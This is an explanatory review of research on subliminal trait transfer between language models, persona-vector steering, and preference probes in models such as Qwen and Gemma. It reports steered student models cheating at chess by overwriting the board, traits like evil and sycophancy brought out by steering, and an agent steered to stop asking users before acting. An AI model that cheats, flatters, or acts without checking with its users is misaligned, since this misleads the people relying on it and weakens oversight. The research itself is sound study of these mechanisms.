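In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a favourite animal from text that never mentions animals. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set up the experiment in four steps:

1. They tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
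2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

A student of this kind names cats more often than the original model does, sometimes with enthusiasm ("Purrfect! Cats, of course!"). *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes than Cloud and colleagues found.

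These studies use "preference" in a narrow sense. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, ask for one-word answers and define a preference for an animal as the proportion of answers that contain it. Nief and colleagues check whether the answer contains a string such as "cat", so "anything but a cat" would count in favour of cats. The student doesn't have to choose between two tasks or give anything up for the animal. A high score by itself shows only that the name comes up often when someone asks for a favourite.

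Even in this sense, the favourite can weaken sharply when the prompt changes. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Each training conversation began with Qwen's default introduction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In the best case, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same introduction, compared with 9% for the original model. The student's figure fell to 13% without the introduction and to 20% with one that called the model ChatGPT.

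Nief and colleagues traced the effect to the model's name. The student had been trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small correction to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. When they applied this correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. When they applied it everywhere except at that word, the effect largely disappeared. The favourite animal therefore depends on a cue in the prompt and isn't a general fact about the model, though one could still say that the character called Qwen has a favourite and the one called ChatGPT doesn't. The effect also failed to appear when they trained all the model's weights.

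### What the student learns

Lists of numbers contain no information about cats that a reader could find, so something else must carry the favourite from teacher to student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that it is mostly a single steering vector. They compute one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

v_teacher = mean(h | "You love cats") − mean(h | neutral instruction)

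v_student = mean(h in the student) − mean(h in the original model)

The second vector is the change in activations from the original model to the student. Both models receive the same neutral instruction, so this vector reflects only what training changed. As training went on, it became closely aligned with the teacher's vector. In students of a teacher with no favourite, the alignment stayed near 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

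On this account, the instruction to love cats moves the teacher's activations along a vector that makes it talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The filter removes any sign of the cats, but the change in the numbers remains, for reasons that are unrelated to cats and differ from model to model. The student learns to write the same numbers. Because it started as a copy of the same model, the easiest way for it to do this is to add a similar vector, which makes it talk about cats too. This would also explain why transfer usually fails between different models.

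Blank and colleagues tested the account by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the resulting numbers had almost no effect on a student. Students picked up the favourite when the teacher was steered with the vector instead of given the instruction. Steering the original model with the student's vector also made it name the animal more often. Undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed over half of the effect.

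They also asked why only some favourites transfer. For 16 animals and three models (Qwen, Llama and OLMo), they measured how often steering made the original model name the animal, and separately whether a student learned it from numbers. The two were correlated (0.75 in Qwen). Four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) never appeared under steering, and students didn't learn them either. Peacocks initially seemed to be an exception. Steering worked well for them, but the student had learned nothing after two passes through the data, though it had learned the preference after ten.

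Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which don't mean anything. The students learned these too, without acquiring any recognisable trait. So students learn a shift in activations from the teacher, and that alone doesn't show that they have come to like anything.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about teachers that get their favourite from an instruction. In their experiments with Gemma and Llama, students of steered teachers behaved as if someone had added the teacher's vector to their activations, but students of instructed teachers didn't. The choice of vector may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the instruction to love cats, and a student could behave as if one vector had been added but not the other. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained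 a single vector directly on the instructed teacher's numbers, and it didn't reliably produce the favourite. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that one vector accounts for most of the effect.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives another rival account, in which training the student is like recovering the teacher's instruction. Making the training more like learning a new instruction strengthened the effect, even in Llama 3 models that had shown little of it. If this is right, the student answers as though someone had told it to love owls. This needn't conflict with Blank and colleagues' account, since they think a steering vector can largely substitute for the instruction. But the student's favourite would then be no better evidence of liking than the teacher's, which came from a sentence in its prompt.

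Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that a student model can learn more from its teacher than a single vector captures. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, while a single vector tuned directly on the counting task reached only 49%. For counts from 11 to 15, higher than any in the teacher's training, the student got 11% right and the vector got none right.

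The gap may not show on the inputs used to fit the vector. In another task, the models had to predict the outputs of a small random network. On ordinary inputs, the vector explained 39% of the variation and the student 38%. On inputs that fell between the whole numbers used in training, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%. These tasks test skills rather than favourites, so the result doesn't refute Blank and colleagues' account of animals. But it suggests that a vector might reproduce a student's answers to 50 questions about favourites without reproducing the rest of what the student learned.

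Dubiński and colleagues also found that a student's actions can change. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. A rise in the frequency of a few words is a poor explanation for this, because this kind of cheating requires actions. But the steering vector came from a search that rewarded cheating and winning, not from amplifying a concept. The result also doesn't show that the students want to win, since a learned habit of cheating would produce the same figures.

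### A favourite with no ranking behind it

A small constructed example shows how a stated favourite can flip in a system that ranks nothing. Suppose that a model answers "What is your favourite animal?" with either "owl" or "dog", and that its final activation is (2, 1). Each word has a readout, a list of numbers that the model combines with the activation to give the word a score. The readout is (0.2, 0.9) for "owl" and (0.9, 0.2) for "dog". The score for "owl" is therefore 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3, and the score for "dog" is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0. The usual formula turns these scores into a probability:

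P(owl) = e^1.3 / (e^1.3 + e^2.0) = 0.33

Now steer with the vector (0, 1) at strength 2.

| | Activation | Score for "owl" | Score for "dog" | Probability of "owl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (2, 1) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| After steering | (2, 3) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.67 |

Steering has changed the favourite from dog to owl, but nothing in the example represents owls as better than dogs. A researcher who counted answers would still report that the preference for owls had doubled. If the question "Which animal do you like least?" produced the same activation, steering would make "owl" the more likely answer to that question too.

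The example also shows how words can be linked. If "eagle" has the readout (0.1, 0.8), training that moves the activation along (0, 1) to make "eagle" more likely will also raise the score for "owl", because both readouts give most weight to the second number. Real models have far more vocabulary words than numbers in an activation, so many readouts have to share directions. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that subliminal learning works through links like this between animals and numbers, such as "owl" and "087". A teacher that loves owls would write 087 more often, and a student that learned to write 087 would say "owl" more often.

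Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested links between words more directly. He trained a teacher model to favour one word, then trained a student model to match the teacher's predictions for every word except that one. The student's probability for the missing word still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. When the word was "owl", the other words whose probabilities rose most included "eagle" and different spellings of "owl". When it was "seven", they were "eight", "nine" and "six".

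The effect depended on these related words. In one run, the word left out of the training target had a probability of 0.49, which fell to 0.03 when its 100 closest neighbours were left out too. Leaving out 100 random words of similar frequency instead changed nothing. Madl also produced a weaker version of the effect without a teacher that favoured anything, by training a student to give more probability to a word's neighbours. It would be odd to say that any of these students had come to like the number seven, and the same mechanism produced the owl result.

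Madl's results also connect the two explanations. A single direction in the activations accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each word's probability rose. He concludes that steering vectors and linked words are "two views of one mechanism", much as in the example with the owl and the dog. But he found only a small effect of this kind when students learned from number sequences, and he doesn't claim it is the main cause there. Schrodi and colleagues had already shown that students still pick up a favourite when the training data leave out the linked numbers.

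Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by a "link" between an animal and a number. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four possibilities: the two may become more or less likely together in the model's outputs, their readouts may point in similar directions, a probe may be able to read the animal from a hidden state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

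Blank and colleagues raise an objection that matters more for the question of liking. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, the student should also answer "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. They report that it never does. The effect therefore depends on whether the question is about liking or disliking, which counts against the simplest association reading. But the effect doesn't require a preference. The teacher's instruction described a character that loves cats, and a student that has learned to imitate that character would answer both questions consistently, regardless of how it acted when its choices affected cats.

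Hadley and Gultepe's steered teachers had no such character to pass on, because the prompts used to make the steering vectors didn't mention love or favourites. To make the vector for cats, they took the activations for "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average over the same request for 55 animals. Students of a teacher steered with this vector still named cats as their favourite more often. So a direction for a topic is enough to raise the score that these studies call a preference. Hadley and Gultepe asked only about favourites, but if the association reading is right about their students, "cat" should also become a more common answer to "What is your least favourite animal?"

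## Do persona directions change what a model does, or only how it talks?

Some persona vectors change a model's decisions as well as its tone, but the decisions usually change less, and in a few experiments they changed in the opposite direction. Most published results are one AI model's ratings of another model's answers, so they can't show how decisions change. Economic games and agents' tool calls are better evidence because researchers can count the choices a model makes.

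### How researchers make a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises, needs only a trait and a plain-language description of it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, give the number of prompts at each stage. For the trait "evil", the steps are:

1. Describe the trait, for instance as actively trying to harm or manipulate people.
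2. Have a language model write five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its absence, along with questions that give the trait a chance to show. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Have the model under study answer 20 questions under all ten instructions, which gives 200 answers.
4. Have another model, the judge, rate every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Discard answers that don't match their instruction, such as a harmless answer to an instruction to be evil.
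5. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer at one layer. The persona vector is the average for the evil answers minus the average for the others.
6. Add the vector, multiplied by a steering strength, to the activations while the model answers 20 new questions. Have the judge rate these answers too.

Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The steered models discussed unethical acts, flattered the user or invented facts, depending on the vector. Steering against a trait a model had picked up in training reduced the trait but also made the model less capable.

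The vector is a difference between averages, so it can mix several behaviors. If an instruction to be evil makes a model both recommend theft and write like a film villain, the vector will reflect both.

### What a trait score measures

A trait score is a judge's rating of a text. Izawa and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human raters, so a high score is decent evidence that a reader would notice the trait. That is enough for humour, and also for hallucination, because a model invents facts by writing. But a model that recommends keeping the cash in the wallet has only given advice, and its score for evil doesn't show what it would do if it could act.

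The same judge also selects the answers used to build the vector and rates the answers the model gives when steered with it. If the judge rates sinister vocabulary as malice, the vector will partly represent sinister vocabulary, and the steered answers' high scores will seem to confirm that the vector represents malice.

Steering can make a model's answers incoherent while barely changing its score on a test of general knowledge, so researchers have to rate coherence separately. Izawa and colleagues found that steering Qwen changed its score on such a test by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where its answers had stopped making sense. Coherence fell faster when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it.

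Izawa and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce these traits. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each of the two models, three heads contributed most to the vectors for all six traits in the study (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and chronic helplessness). Steering only those heads brought out the traits with less loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues named them "Style Modulation Heads" because they mainly affect style and have little effect on facts or instruction-following.

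Evil, humour and helplessness don't seem to involve similar goals, so their dependence on the same three heads more likely reflects a shared manner of speaking. This favours the style reading. However, these experiments mainly measured trait scores and coherence, so they don't show whether the steered models would also have made different decisions.

### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits in two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. Most of the rest were intractable, meaning that steering hardly moved them or the method couldn't produce a vector for them.

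| Kind of trait | Number | Steerable in Qwen3 | Average gain in Qwen3 | Steerable in gpt-oss | Average gain in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (e.g. sarcastic) | 19 | 16 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |
| Clinician (e.g. empathetic) | 17 | 10 | 18.4 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Schoolteacher (e.g. patient) | 8 | 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| AI agent (e.g. resourceful) | 9 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 2.4 |

Hyperbole was among the five most steerable traits in both models. Impoliteness and hallucination were also near the top in Qwen3, as were playfulness and sycophancy in gpt-oss. Steering barely changed the traits of a good agent, such as being goal-oriented or ethical. This looks like strong support for the view that persona directions change only how a model talks, since steering affected showy ways of talking much more than dispositions that matter for getting work done.

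The comparison is less fair than it looks. The agent traits all started at 70 or above on a scale with a maximum of 100, so they had little room to rise, and Zeng and colleagues steered only towards each trait, never away from it. The models also had to describe work rather than do it. A typical question presents a stalled project and asks how the model would proceed, so the score for "goal-oriented" rates the model's description. Zeng and colleagues add that they didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, and that gpt-oss judged its own answers.

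One result suggests that an evil persona doesn't fully replace the model's usual behaviour. gpt-oss refused when instructed to be evil, so there were no evil answers from which to compute a vector. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a version of gpt-oss that someone else had retrained to be amoral, and added it to the original model. The evil score then reached about 62. In some answers, though, the model began to develop harmful content in its written reasoning, then identified it as harmful and returned to the safety policy. This would be hard to explain if steering had changed what the model was trying to achieve.

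### Persona vectors before there is an Assistant

Persona vectors exist long before a model becomes an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model at that point doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who means to cause harm and had the model continue a passage about what Alex would do with a neighbour's wallet.

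Persona vectors extracted after 0.22% of pretraining already worked. The traits developed at different rates: evil was near its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely steerable by the end. Vectors from these early stages still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest ones pointed only partly in the final direction (a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

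A model that has seen 0.22% of its training text has no assistant role and no tasks of its own to like or dislike, so its vector for evil must represent something about the people in the text. This fits the style reading, in which a steered assistant talks like one of those people, and is evidence against the idea that a persona vector is a preference that developers gave the Assistant in post-training.

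But villains in stories act as well as talk. A model that learns to predict how they behave learns something about their choices, and a direction it forms in the process could influence its own choices too. The early appearance of persona vectors therefore doesn't show whether they affect only how a model talks. Testing that requires measuring the decisions a model makes.

### Altruism in economic games

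Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, gave Qwen 2.5-7B such decisions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about things like charity and helping coworkers, and collected answers under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and they kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less. They computed an altruism vector by taking the difference between the average layer 20 activations for the altruistic and self-interested answers.

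None of this involved the games in which they tested the vector:

| Game | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give to another player, who has no say |
| Ultimatum | How much of $100 to offer, knowing that both get nothing if the other player refuses |
| Trust | How much of $100 to send, knowing that it triples and the other player may return some |
| Apology | How much to pay a player to whom it earlier caused a loss of $100 |
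| Overfishing | How many fish to take from a shared lake that collapses if the total exceeds 100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect |

Without steering, the model gave away $15 on average in the Dictator Game. With steering at strength 3, it gave $55. Its offers in the Ultimatum and Apology Games also rose, and it cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Dictator Game is the clearest case because the other player can't respond, so a selfish player has no reason to give anything. In the Ultimatum Game, a higher offer may be prudent, because the other player can refuse a low one.

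The model's explanations changed too. In the Dictator Game, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer at strength −3, 0.2 times without steering and almost never at strength 3. The word "kind" appeared about once per answer at strength 3 and hardly at all otherwise.

If steering had changed only the tone, the model would still have given $15 but written about it more kindly. The style reading can still be partly right, because the model stated its decision and justification in one steered answer. An answer that dwells on kindness is unlikely to end with a small gift, so the kind language may have led to the larger amount. Even then, the persona vector would have changed the decision, though not in the way the preference reading describes.

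Steering away from altruism worked less well. Giving fell slightly as the steering strength went down to −2, but offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again at stronger negative settings. If the vector controlled how much the model values other people's gains, subtracting it should make the model keep more. However, offers had little room to fall from $15, and strong steering in either direction damages the model's answers. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction.

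### When ratings and decisions diverge

In the Apology Game, the judge's altruism ratings tripled between steering strengths 0 and 5, while the amount the model offered rose by only half. Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that the model's talk changed more than its behaviour. The comparison is suggestive but has two weaknesses. An offer that starts above $33 can't triple when the limit is $100, whereas a low rating has room to rise. Strength 5 is also outside the range of −3 to 3 that Sun and Zhang use for most of their analysis. They chose that range because at higher strengths the model's reasons didn't always match its choices and it sometimes switched to Chinese.

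The results for forgiveness are more telling, because Sun and Zhang kept the strength within that range and the two measures moved in opposite directions. They made a forgiveness vector the same way and tested it in eight situations, most of which involved another player with a record of bad behaviour. The judge's forgiveness ratings rose in all of them, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the Trust Game, a partner-choice game and a costly-punishment game.

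In one version of the Trust Game, the other player has kept everything and then apologised. The unsteered model tended to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and point out how much both could gain. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a smaller sum, around $30, as a careful first step. The judge rated this response as very forgiving.

The small sum could be defended as a second chance, but the steered model's choices in the punishment game can't be defended that way. In that game, the other player has taken $15 more than their share, and the model can pay $5 to make them lose $15. Someone who had come to value forgiveness would be less willing to pay for revenge, but the steered model chose punishment more often.

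The way Sun and Zhang made the vector may explain this. Their instructions asked for answers that encourage reconciliation after a betrayal, and such advice often recommends restoring trust slowly. A model steered to write like an adviser on damaged relationships would sound forgiving and send small amounts. This is close to the style reading, except that the style also affected the choice.

### Its own generosity and other people's

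Sun and Zhang also asked whether the altruism vector represents generosity in general or the model's own generosity. They made a second vector from answers in which the model expected other people to be altruistic or selfish. They then reversed the roles in the games, so the model had to predict how much the other player would give it.

The expectations vector overlaps with the original altruism vector, but steering with the expectations vector changed these predictions more, and more often in the intended direction. The same was true for forgiveness.

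This is a problem for the simplest association reading. If the altruism vector only made words about giving more likely, it should affect predictions about gifts roughly as much as decisions to give. We would also expect this result if the model distinguished what it would do from what others will do. A less interesting explanation is that the expectations vector may partly represent optimism, since the instructions behind it asked for optimistic or sceptical views of human nature. Optimism would naturally influence forecasts more than gifts.

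All these results come from one small model. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, filtered the training answers, rated the steered answers and extracted the decisions, so any bias it has could affect every stage. The games were anonymous, and the steered model made only one decision in each, even where the prompt described earlier rounds. A model that gives away $55 once might stop giving after another player exploits it twice.

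### Generosity or equal shares?

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides two controls that Sun and Zhang's experiments lack. It studies a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gives away 46% of its money in the Dictator Game without steering. The researchers gave the model prompts that differed only in telling it to be generous or selfish, and found the 2,048 autoencoder features that differed most between the two prompts.

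They then sorted many of these features by the words each one makes more likely. One group, which they called strategy features, promotes words such as "zero", "minimal", "split" and "equal", and another, the sentiment features, promotes words such as "hate", "sad" and "fun". When they swapped the features' activity between the generous and selfish conditions, one group at a time, the strategy features changed the amounts substantially and the sentiment features changed them very little.

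If persona steering worked by making the model's writing warmer or colder, the sentiment features should have mattered more, so this is evidence against the style reading. It is weaker evidence against the association reading, because "zero" and "equal" almost answer the question of how to divide money. Making "equal" more likely could produce an equal split even in a model that doesn't care about the other player.

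The second control addresses part of this worry. Zhang and colleagues combined the features into one steering vector and used it in other games. In the Trust Game, the model sent 16% of its money without steering, 43% when steered towards generosity and 3% when steered towards selfishness. The same vector hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so steering doesn't simply push numbers up.

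Steering towards generosity also raised the lowest offer that the model would accept in the Ultimatum Game, so the vector may not represent altruism. A more altruistic player should accept lower offers, because refusing one leaves the other player with nothing. Either a preference for equal shares or a higher probability of the word "equal" could explain why the model insisted on more.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the price of giving, so that each unit given away became either 4 units or a quarter of a unit for the other player. Steering raised giving in these games too. The exact amounts could separate the explanations. A player with 100 units who wants both to end up with the same should give 20 in the first case and 80 in the second:

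100 − 20 = 4 × 20 and 100 − 80 = 0.25 × 80

A player who wants each unit to do the most good should give more in the first case than in the second. If steering has only made the words "equal" or "split" more likely, the model should give about 50 in both cases.

The word "equal" can't fully explain Sun and Zhang's main result, because their model gave away $55 on average and so must sometimes have given more than half.

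### Counting what an agent does

In a game, the model still only writes down an amount. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, while it worked on tasks with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user questions. Yap measured the effect by counting tool calls instead of using a judge, whom a confident tone might have swayed.

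Without steering, Yap's agent asked the user 1.04 questions per task and used its other tools 0.30 times. With an autonomy vector at strength 2, it asked 0.12 questions and used the other tools 2.10 times. Zeng and colleagues found that steering hardly changed their agent traits, including autonomy. The different models and methods may explain some of the contrast, but Yap's agent also asked for help often before steering, so its behavior could change a lot.

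Yap also varied when to apply the vector. Adding it only while the model was writing had no detectable effect. Adding it only while the model was reading the task did. A change in writing style should show up when the vector acts on the writing, so the vector seems to have affected an earlier step at which the model settles whether to ask or act. (Yap connects this with the model's unusual architecture, so it may not be true of others.)

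Yap made five vectors, for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference, but all of them mainly affected whether the model acted or asked the user. Even the deference vector made it ask less often. The persistence and risk-taking vectors reduced the number of questions without increasing any other behavior. Steering clearly changed what this model did, but most of the vectors' names misdescribed the change.

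### *The Personality Illusion*

The best-known evidence that personas affect only talk comes from prompts rather than steering. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) told 12 models to be agreeable, gave them a standard personality questionnaire and then tested them for sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a model answers a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The test measures whether the model switches sides.

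Unusually, the analysis measures how well a model's score predicts whether the model had received the agreeable persona. The result is a coefficient, β, which is larger when the score predicts the persona better.

| Score | β | Effect of one standard deviation on the odds of a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported agreeableness | 3.95 (p < 0.001) | Multiplied by about 52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 (p = 0.67) | Multiplied by about 1.03 |

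So the persona showed clearly in what the models said about themselves, but not in whether they gave in to the user. Han and colleagues tried three ways of writing the persona, and the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so at least one version had some effect. A persona with strong self-control also changed the models' descriptions of themselves but had no reliable effect on how many risks they took in a card game.

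This pattern fits the view that persona prompts change only how a model talks, but it doesn't show that persona vectors are equally superficial. Sun and Zhang's vector changed the model's gifts of money, but so did their instructions to be altruistic, which suggests that the choice of trait and task matters more than whether the model is prompted or steered.

### Do the tasks measure the traits?

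Han and colleagues' sycophancy task may not measure agreeableness, which covers warmth, trust and consideration. Someone can have all three without changing their mind about a moral dilemma. If so, a model could become thoroughly agreeable and still get the same score.

Several of the same researchers took up this objection in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that broad personality traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They asked 11 models more specific questions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. Broad traits still predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour, but when the specific questions and the task were in one conversation, the answers predicted it about as well as people's stated intentions predict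 theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40 over three tasks.

The reply is therefore partly right, since the earlier study used a questionnaire that was unlikely to work. But the improvement for sycophancy disappeared when Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, with the correlation falling from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' answers stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed depending on whether those answers were in the same conversation. For honesty, the correlation fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53.

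Giving the models personas didn't restore the link between self-description and behaviour for sycophancy, where the correlation reached only 0.09. In most cases, though, the personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations. A model can therefore describe itself consistently without behaving as it describes.

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addressed the objection by testing its tasks on people first. It kept 11 tasks in which people's decisions correlated with their scores on the relevant part of a personality questionnaire, though some correlations were weak (0.21 for trust). It then had 14 models play characters who were high or low in a trait, with targets of 4 and 2 on a five-point scale. In 12 of the models, the questionnaire answers were closer to the targets than the decisions were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the targets by an average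 of 0.31 points on the questionnaire and 0.54 on the decisions.

Yang and colleagues emphasise this gap, but their figures also show that personas affected decisions. A model that ignored its persona would get the same decision score both times, and so miss targets of 4 and 2 by at least 1 point on average. Every model did better than that, though the smallest only barely, with an average miss of 0.92. Some of the improvement may come from how the models wrote rather than what they decided, because the judge scored each decision together with a short written explanation.

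### What a change of style leaves unexplained

The view that persona directions change only how a model talks accounts well for most trait scores, including the large gains for hyperbole and impoliteness. It also explains why ratings of forgiveness could rise while the model's choices became harsher, and why an agreeable persona changed questionnaire answers but not how often models gave in to users. In each case, a researcher with only the judge's ratings or the model's self-description would have overestimated the change in its behaviour.

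A change in how the model talks can't account for the $40 increase in the Dictator Game or for an agent that stops asking questions and starts running code, because these are changes in what the model chose. The altruism vector came from answers to moral dilemmas, but it also raised how much money the model gave and how often it cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Holding across formats is one sign of a preference, and a link between words would be less likely to carry over in this way.

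A change in choices still isn't necessarily a change in preferences. The model gave away imaginary money, so it lost nothing. It also made its choices as a player in a game, whereas Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose which task it would actually carry out. Sun and Zhang's altruistic instructions made the model more generous without steering, and they moved its activations along the same vector. Steering may therefore have much the same effect as telling the model to play someone generous, and a model can follow that instruction whether or not it cares what the other player gets.

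## Is there an internal direction that tracks what a model prefers?

Gilg and colleagues measured which tasks Gemma-3-27B picks, looked for a direction in its activations that predicts those picks, and then steered with that direction to see whether the picks changed. Persona vector research starts instead from a description of a character and tests afterwards whether the resulting vector changes any choices. When Gemma was acting as its default Assistant, the direction predicted its picks and steering changed them. This is probably the best evidence so far that steering can act on something like a preference. But the same method failed to steer a larger model, and the direction may represent something about a task other than its appeal.

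### From choices to utilities

To compare thousands of tasks, Gilg and colleagues needed one score for each. They adapted a method that *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had applied to 23 language models. Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, letting it answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

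They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the appeal of an option as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. Option i has an average appeal μi and a spread σi, and the language model picks i over j whenever i happens to have the higher appeal:

P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²))

The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. If the gap between two averages is 1 and both spreads are 1, the number in the brackets is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the probability is 0.76. A gap of 2 gives 0.92. An option's fitted utility is its μ. The μs are all fitted together so that the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible.

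Some sets of choices don't fit the formula. Suppose all spreads are 1 and a model picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time. It should then pick A over C 92% of the time. If it usually picks C instead, no set of utilities can fit its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models got larger, and that such cycles occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

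Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". That seems too strong, because a good fit shows that a model's choices are consistent but not why. If a model always picked the option with more railway words, its choices would never form a cycle, and its fitted utilities would reflect only the number of railway words. The same objection applies to the linear probes they trained to predict utilities from activations. The probes became more accurate as models grew, but they could have been detecting any property that the choices depend on.

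### Training the probe

Gilg and colleagues used 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real requests to ChatGPT, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that put a model's values in conflict. Gemma had to complete the task it chose, not just state a preference. The tasks make nearly 18 million pairs, so an algorithm concentrated on pairs that had close estimated utilities and included tasks with few comparisons so far.

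An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that about 15 comparisons per task gave stable results. Utilities from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Gemma strongly favoured maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests. In the later data, its favourites included a comic story set in the television series *Outlander*, and a request for false anti-ageing claims about herbal supplements ranked near the bottom.

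Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma one task at a time and recorded its activations at the token that closes the user's message. They then fitted a linear probe to predict each task's utility from these activations, and the probe's weights are the preference vector. The comparisons between tasks were used only to calculate the utilities, so anything the probe detects is present when Gemma has read a single task and has no alternative to compare it with.

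A probe could do well just by recognising topics, for instance by giving every maths problem a high score. Gilg and colleagues therefore also trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the correlations between predicted and fitted utilities, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | New tasks, familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
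| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The probe performs only slightly worse on new topics, so it relies mostly on something that topics have in common. This could still be a property of the task, such as how harmful or how clearly specified it is, rather than the model's preference for it.

### Steering one task or both

Steering the words of the two tasks in opposite directions changed how often Gemma chose a task from about 1% to about 99%. Gilg and colleagues measured this on 150 pairs of tasks, with balanced combinations of harmful and harmless ones. Random directions of the same length had no effect, so the result depends on which direction is used. The intervention was fairly small, at most 6% of the typical length of an activation.

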